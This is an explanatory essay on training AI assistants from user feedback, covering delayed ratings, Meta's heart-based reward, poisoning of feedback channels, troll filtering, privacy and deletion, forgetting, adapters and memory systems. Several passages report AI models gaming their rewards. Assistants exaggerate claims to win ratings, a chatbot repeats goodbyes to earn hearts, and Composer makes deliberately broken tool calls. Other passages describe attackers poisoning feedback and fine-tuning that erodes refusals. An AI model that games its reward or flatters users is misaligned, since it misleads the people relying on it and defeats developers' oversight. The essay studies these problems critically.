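If people rate an answer badly once they see its consequences, one solution is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with shopping assistants. Someone who rates an assistant immediately is rating the purchase they expect, so the assistant can raise its rating by raising their expectations. The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.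 The assistant's claims couldn't change that outcome, so exaggerating could do less to raise the later rating.

Language models simulated the shoppers during training. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real people, who rated them out of 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
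|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings could hardly tell the two assistants apart, although one of them left most of its users with regrets.

The experiment was a favourable case for delayed ratings, though. The purchases weren't real, the answer arrived within minutes, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a clear-cut question. Someone who leaves their job on a chatbot's advice may not know for years whether it was a good idea, and the Claude users who adopted false beliefs might never give the conversation a low rating.

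A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't reveal how the advice turned out, and HH did well on return visits too. Companies may still be tempted to use return visits as a substitute for that information. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people did what they came to do than about how long they stayed, but that it also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly.

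### Scoring accuracy separately

Developers can also use approval as one reward among several and rely on the others to protect accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its Meta AI chatbot. Users add a heart to about one in a thousand messages. Meta trained a small model to predict hearts, then used its predictions to train a much larger chat model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' judgements.

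Meta compared three weights for hearts while keeping the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards at 0.7 and 0.3. It tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
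| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye over and over to people who were still talking.

Han and colleagues say the 28% gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts are so rare that the gain amounts to 28 more per 100,000 messages. The lower weight looks like a better tradeoff, although its true effect on hearts could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

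The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone. That makes a separate reward for accuracy essential, but Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so it did not score the answers it trained for hearts on helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer has a high helpfulness score. In the restaurant example, a minimum quality of 0.8 would rule out the flattering answer, however much people liked it, if the grader caught the unpaid rent. The grader that missed the rent gave the answer 0.8, so the answer would pass.

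The other evidence suggests that separate rewards help but are not reliable. OpenAI says its primary reward restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened its influence, and Williams and colleagues' veto worked in some settings but not others. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the reward model neither worsened the problem nor reduced it.

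### Answers that a program can check

Training on user approval ought to be safer for coding than for personal advice, because code can fail a test even if the user likes it. Some indirect evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential mostly in non-technical subjects, such as relationships and health, and Meta's biggest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship. But none of these studies trained a model on approval in both areas and compared the results.

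A check also has to be part of the reward. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a look at the booking system would have easily exposed the false bookings, but the training relied on users who couldn't see it. A model can also get around a badly designed score without flattering anyone, as Composer did by deliberately making broken tool calls.

The programmer in our example can run the code to find out whether `read_table` works. But if they ask for an opinion, such as whether they should rewrite the whole application over a weekend, they have no test to run, and the assistant that says yes will probably get the better rating.

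## One model, many users: sabotage, disagreement and privacy

When a shared model learns from user feedback, one user's thumbs-up for a flattering answer also changes the answers other users get. Some people will exploit this. Others will sincerely want opposite things from the model, and many would rather not have their conversations used for training.

### Pranks, spam and a chatbot called Tay

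Data poisoning is corrupting a model by planting misleading material in the data it learns from. People were doing this to systems that learn from users long before ChatGPT.

In 2010 Facebook let users propose translations of its interface and vote on them. Members of a Turkish forum coordinated their votes for a bogus translation, so when a message failed to send, Turkish users read that it was because of their tiny penis. The Register's *Turkish pranksters load Facebook Translate with swears* (2010) reports that the winning translations apparently went live without anyone checking them.

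In a later case, Microsoft's Bing translated "Daesh", an Arabic acronym for the Islamic State group, as "Saudi Arabia". According to The Independent's *Microsoft search engine Bing translates Isis acronym 'Daesh' to 'Saudi Arabia'*, a translation could become Bing's default if more than 1,000 people suggested it. A Microsoft vice president in Saudi Arabia suspected manipulation, but Digital Journal reported that nobody had established the cause.

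The best-documented attacks targeted Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers reporting huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Attackers also report competitors' legitimate content as abusive. Bursztein advises designers to assume that someone will abuse any feedback mechanism they build.

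Language models are vulnerable too: *LLM Hypnosis* reports that a single ordinary account's feedback can plant false claims in a model trained on it.

Tay, the most famous example, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, and in less than a day it was praising Hitler. According to a company post reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Microsoft had built filters, stress-tested the bot and expected it to improve by talking to more people. CNN (2016) reported that users could tell Tay to "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. A fixed model with that feature would have posted the same things. Tay does show how quickly a public chatbot attracts people who want to break it.

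### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta expected trolls when it put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, online in August 2022. Visitors could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. Meta's paper *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes training methods that discard suspicious feedback or give it less weight, and reports that training that judges users by their behaviour across conversations works better than standard training. Meta later used the conversations to train BlenderBot 3x.

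*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to filter out trolls' feedback. The software trains a model on part of the feedback and uses it to predict the labels in the rest. If too many of one user's labels contradict the predictions, say eight out of ten, that suggests a troll, and the software discards everything from that user. For everyone else, it discards only the labels that contradict the predictions, since an occasional odd label could be a slip.

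Researchers tested several filters on a small artificial dataset of messages labelled safe or unsafe. Half of the simulated users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels misclassified 31% of new messages. Judging each label separately cut this to 19%, and also considering the user's record cut it to 12%. Removing the trolls' data perfectly would have cut it to 8%.

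The filters failed against trolls who submitted only subtly toxic messages and always labelled them safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the filter that had worked best before. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the filter had little to compare them with. When all the users were honest, the same filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5% because it threw away some good labels.

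Filtering out unreliable users had a modest benefit on BlenderBot's real data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. They trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and its judgments of which messages were good matched those of paid annotators 80.7% of the time. Filtering raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about a quarter as many labels from paid annotators reached 88.8%.

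Trolls were probably not the main problem with the users' feedback, and someone who insults a chatbot may still use the thumbs-up button honestly. The annotators judged that 81% of the messages users had liked in hostile conversations were good, compared with 92% in ordinary ones.

In the final evaluation, people judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. So a developer can learn from a public that includes many trolls. But the reward model behind this gain combined users' reactions with paid annotators' labels and existing safety datasets. In smaller experiments, training directly on users' reactions had brought no significant gain.

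### Limiting each account's influence

A simpler defence is to limit how much any one account counts. Suppose 8,000 honest users vote once each on whether an answer is good, and 200 hostile accounts vote 50 times each. The hostile accounts cast 10,000 of the 18,000 votes, or 56%, and win. If only one vote per account counts, they have 200 votes out of 8,200, or 2.4%.

The limit also applies to the people whose feedback is most valuable. The maintainer of our programmer's library might correctly report 50 separate errors and still have no more influence than someone who pressed a button once by accident. Bursztein suggests a compromise in which each further report from an account counts for less. For example, the first could count fully, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on.

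| Rule | Hostile accounts' share of the vote | What 50 reports from one account are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts fully | 56% | 50 |
| Each further vote counts for less | 10% | 4.5 |
| One vote per account | 2.4% | 1 |

False accounts defeat all of these rules, because the rules count accounts rather than people. Under the strictest one, an attacker with 8,001 accounts would outvote all the honest users. Bursztein says the industry's widespread use of limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts. A developer can make accounts harder to get, for instance by counting only paying customers, but then it loses honest reports from users who don't pay.

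An attacker needs far fewer accounts to win on an obscure subject. If only 150 honest users comment on a rarely used function, the original 200 hostile accounts have 57% of the votes on it, even with the strictest limit. The Turkish pranksters only had to outvote the people who cared about the wording of one error message. Developers therefore need to look at who is voting on each subject as well as the total.

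Frequent updates make sabotage harder to defend against. Bursztein recommends telling attackers as little as possible about whether an attempt worked, and as late as possible. A company that releases a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, lets attackers find out the same day. But if the company notices the damage, it can also repair it the same day.

### When honest users disagree

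A filter that discounts unusual feedback will also discount feedback from honest people with unusual needs. The software that Ju and colleagues tested has trouble distinguishing trolls from people who often disagree with the majority. Even without a filter, averaging everyone's corrections can make a model worse for a minority.

Suppose 80% of an assistant's users write the month first in dates and 20% write the day first. A spreadsheet contains the date 03/04, with no other clue to what it means. If the assistant assumes that the month comes first with probability *q*, it will be right for the majority with probability *q* and for the minority with probability 1 − *q*. Its average accuracy is

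0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

If the assistant starts by guessing, *q* is 0.5 and it is right half the time for everyone. Average accuracy rises with *q*, so training on everyone's corrections pushes *q* past 0.8, the majority's share of the users, all the way to 1. Average accuracy then rises from 50% to 80%, while accuracy for the minority falls from 50% to zero.

An A/B test would show complaints falling from half of all answers to a fifth, which would look like a success. The developer would see the damage only by checking the results for each group of users separately, which requires knowing which group each user belongs to.

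The best solution here is to give the assistant more information. It could ask which date format the user prefers, or infer it from the user's location, instead of choosing one format for everyone. Telling users apart is useful for dates, but it isn't always desirable. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the same ability let the model find the few users who would reward harmful encouragement.

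More information doesn't settle every dispute, because people who agree on what a word refers to can still disagree about whether a translation is offensive. Google labels some translations in Google Translate "Contains disputed language" and says it can't always fix them, partly because users disagree about what is correct. When BlenderBot's users flagged a message as inappropriate, Meta's paid annotators rated it good 46% of the time. Some of those flags may have been malicious, but others must have come from people with different standards.

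*Remember*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM about models that learn while in use, raises the question of how one model could learn coherently from many users at once. It mentions federated learning, which combines what separate copies of a model have learned, usually by averaging their weights. Averaging doesn't resolve disagreements. If each of the two groups in the date example trained its own copy, the copies would still have to be merged into one model.

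### Who could decide

When users disagree, the developer often decides. It can act quickly and check a factual correction instead of counting votes, for example by running the code to see whether `load_table` still exists. But on matters of taste or values it imposes its own view, sometimes without noticing. Xu and colleagues judged users' feedback by whether it agreed with paid annotators. That is a reasonable way to catch trolls, but it treats the annotators as right wherever the two groups have different standards, so it can't show whether the users had a point.

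Users could instead elect a panel to settle disputes. The panel would have a better claim to represent them, but most people won't vote in an election about a chatbot, and a small organized group could win it, much as the Turkish forum did.

A panel drawn at random is harder for hostile users to take over. If the developer picked 100 of the 8,200 accounts in the earlier example, it would expect only two or three hostile ones. The draw would still need protection against false accounts. A random panel also preserves the majority's advantage, because people who write the day first in dates would get about 20 of the 100 seats and could lose every vote. One remedy is to require that no change make any sizeable group much worse off, and to let the panel decide which groups count.

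Panels are slow, so they suit general rules, such as "ask when a date is ambiguous", better than thousands of individual corrections. For individual corrections, Ju and colleagues point to Wikipedia, whose editors police vandalism directly. Trusted users of an AI model could similarly review corrections before they reach the training data, though they would need to see at least parts of other people's conversations.

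The last option is to let each user decide for their own copy of the model. This works well for date formats and writing styles, but not for disagreements about how a model should treat other people. If an assistant describes a user's neighbour as a thief, the neighbour has a stake in that answer, no matter who owns the copy.

### What users agree to

Most major consumer chatbots are trained on users' conversations unless the users opt out. The table compares four of them, based mainly on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Microsoft's page on Copilot's privacy controls.

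| Service | Do ordinary chats train the models? | What the company may still use after an opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Whole conversations that the user rates |
| Claude | If the user allows it | Whole conversations that the user rates, and chats flagged for safety review |
| Gemini | Yes, unless the user opts out | Feedback and up to 24 hours of recent chats |
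| Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | Conversations, for product improvements other than training AI models |

Gemini users previously had to switch off their chat history to keep new conversations out of training. Google is now introducing a separate switch for training, according to UA.News' *Google introduces separate chat history and AI training settings*, but users have to find it and turn training off themselves. The table's feedback entry comes from Google's August 2026 policy, which describes the old arrangement.

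Anthropic and Wheeler (2025) describe Claude's default for training on user data differently. In August 2025, Anthropic told existing users that they would have to choose a training setting by 8 October to keep using the service (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic presents this as users choosing to allow training. Wheeler classes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it.

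Meta's agent Muse, launched in September 2026, also lets the company use people's queries by default but has an option to turn this off, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). In November 2025, by contrast, PolitiFact found no way for users of Meta's chatbot on Facebook or Instagram to opt out.

The exceptions for feedback matter most for user-driven improvement. Suppose our programmer has opted out of training and presses thumbs-down when the assistant suggests `load_table`. OpenAI's policy then allows the company to train on the whole conversation, which could include the employer's code and a spreadsheet of customers' names. Developers need the context because a rating is almost useless without it. But the programmer may think they are reporting one line, and the customers haven't agreed to anything. A better button would show users what it will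 send and let them remove parts of it.

Consent also affects whose corrections a model learns from. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, although the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for feedback those customers submit. Lawyers and accountants are probably better than most people at spotting errors in legal and financial answers, but much of what they notice at work never reaches the shared model. Protecting their clients' privacy is worth losing those corrections, but the loss makes the remaining feedback less representative.

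### Personal details in the weights

Language models mostly learn general patterns, but they can also memorize particular passages, especially ones that appear many times in the training data. A model that has memorized someone's address might repeat it to a stranger.

Companies try to prevent this before and after training. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company separates chats from users' account details, filters or obscures sensitive data, and trains Claude not to repeat personal information from its training data. But a conversation about a diagnosis or a dispute at work can contain personal information even without the user's name, as Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* points out. Training a model not to repeat information also doesn't remove it from the weights.

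An attacker may learn private information even if the model never repeats the text. Bursztein describes attacks that can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, an attacker who found that someone's record was among them would learn that person's diagnosis.

### Why deletion is hard

Deleting a stored conversation doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. UA.News reports that Google won't remove Gemini chats that it has already reviewed and included in training data. Anthropic lets people ask it to delete their personal data, but warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex.

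Removing a conversation's effect from a trained model is difficult because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. If one person's conversation shifted the weights slightly on Monday, Tuesday's update was calculated from the shifted weights, and every later update also depended on that shift. Subtracting Monday's shift from today's weights wouldn't produce the model that would have existed without the conversation.

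The dependable way to remove a conversation's influence is to go back to a checkpoint from before it and repeat all the later training without it. For a model that is updated every five hours, a deletion request that arrives after 30 days would mean repeating 144 updates. Even that wouldn't remove all of the influence from a model trained on live reactions, because later users were reacting to checkpoints that had already learned from the conversation, and nobody can collect the reactions they would have had to a model that hadn't.

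A developer can prepare for deletion requests by dividing its users into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each group's data, and combining the models' answers in the product. When someone asks for their data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model for that person's group. However, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and every query has to run through all 20 models, which would be very expensive with large language models.

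Bursztein describes a related method, PATE, which also splits the training data between several models but adds random noise when it combines their answers. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular person's data was in the training set, but only if no one person's data has much effect on the result. Limiting each person's effect also makes sabotage harder, as a limit on each account does, but it has the same drawback. If only one programmer reports that `load_table` no longer exists, the model probably won't learn it from that report.

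## Where to store what a model learns

Corrections stored in a model's shared weights are hard to delete, and training on them can make the model worse at things it already did well. Storing corrections as notes avoids both problems, but a note only helps if the software finds it when it's needed. Adapters fall somewhere between shared weights and notes on these tradeoffs.

### How new training erases old skills

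Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports that it is just as inevitable in today's large language models.

A toy model with two weights shows how learning something new can damage an old skill. The model multiplies its first input by *a*, multiplies its second by *b* and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) give 2. This is the right answer, and it represents the old skill. A user then points out that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Since the second input is zero, *b* has no effect on this answer, and training changes only *a*, from 1 to 3. The model now gets the new case right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the inputs (1, 1).

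The model could have gotten both cases right with *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Training on the correction alone did not find those values, because nothing in the new example depended on *b*. A language model has billions more weights, but training still reduces the error only on the examples it is given.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model a series of new facts, then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all the weights and by 71% when they trained a LoRA adapter.

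But forgetting isn't always this bad. The four models that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on users' follow-up messages scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test after training as before. This may be because thousands of varied conversations exercise many of a model's existing skills, while a list of isolated facts exercises very few.

### Why safety training can fade

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also comes from training and depends on the same weights as everything else, so further training can weaken it. In the 2023 paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's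 GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from about 5% to over 30%. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

Those models are old, and newer ones may hold up better, but the same mechanism still applies. Almost no example in a collection like Alpaca requires a refusal, so training on it mostly rewards the model for doing what it is told. Training on users' reactions could reward compliance even more strongly, since people complain about refusals even when the model was right to refuse.

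Training data can also cause damage unrelated to its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. User data can contain such flaws too, because programmers often keep flawed code without noticing. Real coding sessions contain far fewer flaws than Betley's data, so I wouldn't expect an effect that large. Still, a developer has to retest a shared model's safety after an update, even one that only covers spreadsheets.

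### Protecting what the model could already do

The most direct remedy is **replay**, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the toy model trains on the old case and the correction together, it arrives at *a* = 3 and *b* = −1. Replay preserves whatever the old examples cover, but each old example adds to the training. Using one for every new example doubles the amount.

Replay also works at a large scale. TiC-LM, a test catalogued in the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), continues a model's pretraining through 114 snapshots of the web in date order and checks whether the model learns the newer material and keeps the older. Its creators reported in 2025 that a model with replay could do about as well as one retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computing. They found replay crucial for general web text and less important for some specialized subjects.

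Getting the old examples is often the harder problem. A company that builds on an open model usually has the weights but not the data behind them. IBM notes that some replay methods regenerate earlier data instead, so the quality of the replay depends on the model that generates it. Replaying users' old conversations also requires keeping them, which makes deletion requests harder to honour.

A small replay store also loses old lessons. Kongsilp replayed the 150 most recent training examples each night, which covered about 40 to 50 lessons in the shopping experiments. An agent that learned 20 lessons a day would rehearse only about the last two days' worth. That might be enough for a habit the agent uses constantly, but a correction about year-end accounts would drop out of the store long before the agent needed it again.

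**Penalizing changes to important weights** doesn't require the old examples during the new training. The developer estimates how much each weight matters to existing skills, then trains the model to reduce

error on new material + λ × sum over all weights of [ importance × (new value − old value)² ],

where λ sets how strongly to protect the past. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

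In the toy model, *a* and *b* matter equally to the old case. If the penalty for changing each weight is as strong as the penalty for error on the new case, training settles on *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The model then gives 2 instead of 3 on the new case, which it has only half learned, and 3 instead of 2 on the old case, which it used to get right. Because the penalty protects each weight separately, training misses the solution in which *b* falls to offset the rise in *a*. The method also needs two extra numbers for every weight, the old value and the importance. For Composer 2, that would be about two trillion more numbers to hold during training.

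The third approach is to **update only a few weights**, chosen because existing skills rarely use them. Lin and colleagues used a model with a large table of memory slots that reads only a few slots for each token. They updated just the slots that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. The model learned as much as with the other methods, but its score on the old questions fell by 11% instead of 89%. The main drawback is that most models don't have such a table. The result also comes from a small model learning facts, which are easier to confine to a few slots than a skill like writing clearly.

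### The arithmetic of a million adapters

To see how small an adapter can be, suppose one layer of a model contains a matrix *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million. A rank-8 LoRA adapter adds two thin matrices, *A* (8 by 4,096) and *B* (4,096 by 8). For an input *x*, the layer's output changes from *Wx* to

*Wx* + *B*(*Ax*).

*A* reduces the 4,096 numbers in *x* to eight, and *B* expands those eight to 4,096. Together they contain 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many as *W*. Reducing the input to eight numbers also limits what the adapter can learn, because its correction at this point can depend on only eight features of the input.

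A model with around 8 billion weights might have 128 matrices of this size. A rank-8 adapter for all of them has about 8.4 million numbers and takes up 16.8 megabytes at two bytes per number. The table compares this adapter with a full copy of the model and with 500 notes of 200 characters.

| What the provider stores | For one user | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
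| Rank-8 adapter | 16.8 MB | 16.8 TB |
| 500 short notes | 0.1 MB | 0.1 TB |

So a million adapters would fit on a rack of ordinary disks. Running them is manageable too. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, and providers keep this affordable by handling many users at once, so that each reading serves all of them. With 100 users and 100 adapters, the chip reads the 16 gigabytes of shared weights once and another 1.7 gigabytes of adapters, about 10% more. With 100 full copies, it would read 1,600 gigabytes.

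Training is the larger expense. If updating one adapter took a minute on one chip, updating a million every night would take almost 17,000 chip-hours, or about 700 chips running around the clock. The provider would also have a million slightly different models to test.

A note would carry over unchanged to a new base model, but an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with. When the developer releases a better base model, every user needs a new adapter, and the provider can train one only if it has kept that user's corrections.

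According to Kongsilp's summary of earlier research, adapters learn less than full training but also forget less. The 71% drop that Lin and colleagues measured shows that an adapter can still block old skills while attached. Removing the adapter restores those skills, along with the original safety training.

A larger adapter trained on varied work can do better. The legal AI company Harvey trained a rank-64 adapter for Kimi K3, an open model, on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. On Harvey's own benchmark, the share of tasks the model completed perfectly rose by 9 percentage points. Its legal knowledge held steady, and its score on one set of hard professional questions went from 36.0% to 36.8%. These tests were all close to the field it trained in, so they are weak evidence about its other skills. The training used roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months, which a law firm might pay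 for but a single lawyer wouldn't.

### What Engram has shown so far

Engram, a startup that launched in June 2026 with $98 million from investors, wants to train a model for every team. CTech's *AI startup Engram raises $98 million at $600 million valuation* reports that it has 13 employees. Sequoia Capital, one of the investors, interviewed Lin, now a co-founder, in *Memory and Continual Learning*. Lin says Engram trains several kinds of adapters on a team's documents and conversations so that the model doesn't need to look everything up again for each question.

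Training directly on the documents works poorly. Jack Morris, another co-founder, explains in AI Engineer's *Scaling Compute on Context* (2026) that a model can learn to reproduce financial reports almost perfectly and still fail to answer questions about them. Engram instead uses software to generate questions and tasks from the documents, and trains the model on those.

The idea grew out of an academic method called Cartridges. When a model reads a document, it builds up a large working memory, and Cartridges trains a much smaller substitute that has nearly the same effect. According to the paper's abstract, as quoted by Amplify Partners, the method matches the quality of a model with the documents in its context window while using 38.6 times less memory. Stanford HAI says a Cartridge takes more energy to produce but less in regular use.

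The evidence for Engram's own models comes from a test with Harvey on an invented law firm. Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, describe the firm, which Engram helped to build. It has 266 client matters, 9,288 files and 108 million tokens of text, far too much for any context window. Engram trained an open model with 27 billion weights to study the files, storing what it learned partly in the weights and partly in a million tokens of notes. Harvey reports these results:

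- The model met over 15% more of the grading criteria and completed nearly 10% more tasks.
- It used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed.
- Each query cost 90% less than with leading general models, at competitive quality.
- It earned 190.8 points per 100,000 tokens, compared with 129.3 for the most efficient general model.

These are good results for a fairly small model. But the invented firm is tidier than a real one, and the test can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the notes. The 90% saving per query also leaves out the cost of studying. If studying cost $10,000 and cut the price of a query from 50 cents to 5, the firm would break even after about 22,000 queries, and the files would eventually change enough to need studying again.

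Engram (2026) claimed much larger savings at its launch, saying its models match or outperform the best general ones with up to 100 times fewer tokens. Its investor Kleiner Perkins says they use 1 to 10% of the tokens. By comparison, the 58% cut is a factor of 2.4, and the gain in points per token over the best general model is a factor of about 1.5. A Notion co-founder, quoted in Venture Capital Access Online's *Engram Launches with $98M to Build AI That Actually Knows Your Organization* (2026), said Notion's own tests used ten times fewer tokens, but gave no details. The Microsoft 365 project is still a pilot, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

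Engram also describes its models as getting better the more people use them. Morris was more careful, saying that gains in early experiments levelled off as training went on, and that continued training can overwrite earlier learning. Harvey's results are for documents that don't change, and they don't include a user correcting the model or a check on whether the studying weakened its refusals. I would like to see a test in which a partner at the firm reverses a policy and someone counts how often the model still follows the old one a week later.

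### How notes work

A memory system has fewer secrets. It usually works in three steps:

1. The software writes a note, either because the user asked it to or because a model picked something out of the conversation.
2. It files the note so that it can search by keyword or by meaning. To search by meaning, it converts each note into a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.
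3. When a new request arrives, it looks for the closest matches and adds them to the model's input.

Suppose our programmer's assistant has saved the note "use `read_table`, not `load_table`". If it later writes `read_table` in a project with an old version of the library, the programmer can find that note and add "from version 3 onwards". Nobody could find and edit the rule this way if it were stored in an adapter's weights.

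Harvey cites saved notes in its answers the same way it cites documents, so a lawyer can see which preference affected a draft. Harvey's *Your Preferences, Committed to Memory* adds that users can review, edit or delete all their notes in one place, and that administrators can control how the whole organization uses them. Notes saved automatically need more supervision, because people can't correct a note they don't know about.

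Deleting a note isn't always enough, however. If the software has already copied its contents into a summary or another note, those copies have to be deleted too. But they are still text, so it is at least possible to search for them.

### Do memory systems learn?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents get better at a series of related tasks. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with misleading labels. For instance, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

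The researchers ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A gain of 25% means that experience got the agent a quarter of the way from its starting score to a perfect score. Measuring gain this way avoids crediting a model with learning when it was already good at the start.

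The table shows some of the results. "Full history" means keeping everything in the context window. With the notepad, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts notes automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after every task.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
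| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is clearly true of ACE, which cost over three times as much as full history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is less clear for Mem0, which had almost the same gain as full history with GPT-5.4. Mem0's overall score was lower (15.1% against 20.1%), but the margins of error overlap.

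Even the best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones might do better, but each series also had only tens of tasks. Keeping the full history should become less attractive over months of work. If each task adds 10,000 tokens and the model rereads everything each time, 100 tasks require reading about 50 million tokens, compared with 1 million if it starts afresh for each task.

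A second benchmark, *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is closer to learning from users. It gives memory systems simulated feedback on one set of tasks and tests them on others, using 11 datasets that include legal questions and creative writing. None of the three advanced memory systems consistently beat plain retrieval, which stores the old conversations unedited and searches them. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, a model with no memory beat both the advanced systems and plain retrieval.

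Ai and colleagues suggest this is because the memory systems treat everything, including feedback about how to do a task, as a fact to look up later. That works for "The client is based in Leeds", but "Your summaries bury the main point" is a lesson about a skill, and retrieving it doesn't show the model where the main point is.

### How notes fail

**Missed retrieval** is the most basic failure. A note about `read_table` doesn't help if the programmer asks for "a way to get the sales figures in" and the search doesn't connect the two. Biderman, who runs Engram, argues that the main difficulty with retrieval is knowing what to look for, and results from the invented law firm give this some support. Pereyra and Grupen tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on it without having them study it first. Both took at least five minutes per task and met only about half of the criteria. They mostly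 reasoned correctly about the files they found, but stopped looking too soon. When a task required a long list of relevant cases, neither model produced a complete list.

**Stale notes** cause the opposite problem, because the system finds notes it shouldn't use. In the database tasks, agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the notepad was best for carrying lessons from one version of a task to the next, but it was slow to incorporate new information. Keeping the full history helped agents adapt faster. Dating each note would help, as would a rule that recent observations override old notes, but neither helps when the new observation is wrong.

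**Storing more notes** takes processing time as well as space in the context window. MemoryOS, one of the systems in MemoryBench, usually took over 17 seconds to store what it learned from a single case. At that rate, processing 10,000 conversations one after another would take 47 hours. Extra notes can also make answers worse. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Lin complains about assistants that mix up work and private life, and imagines one recommending bed sheets because the user trained a model last week.

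### Which corrections belong where

When asked what should go into the weights and what should be stored outside them and looked up, Biderman called it "an unsolved problem". Nobody has yet tested notes, adapters and shared training on the same stream of real corrections, so any recommendation involves some guesswork, though the kind of correction narrows the choice.

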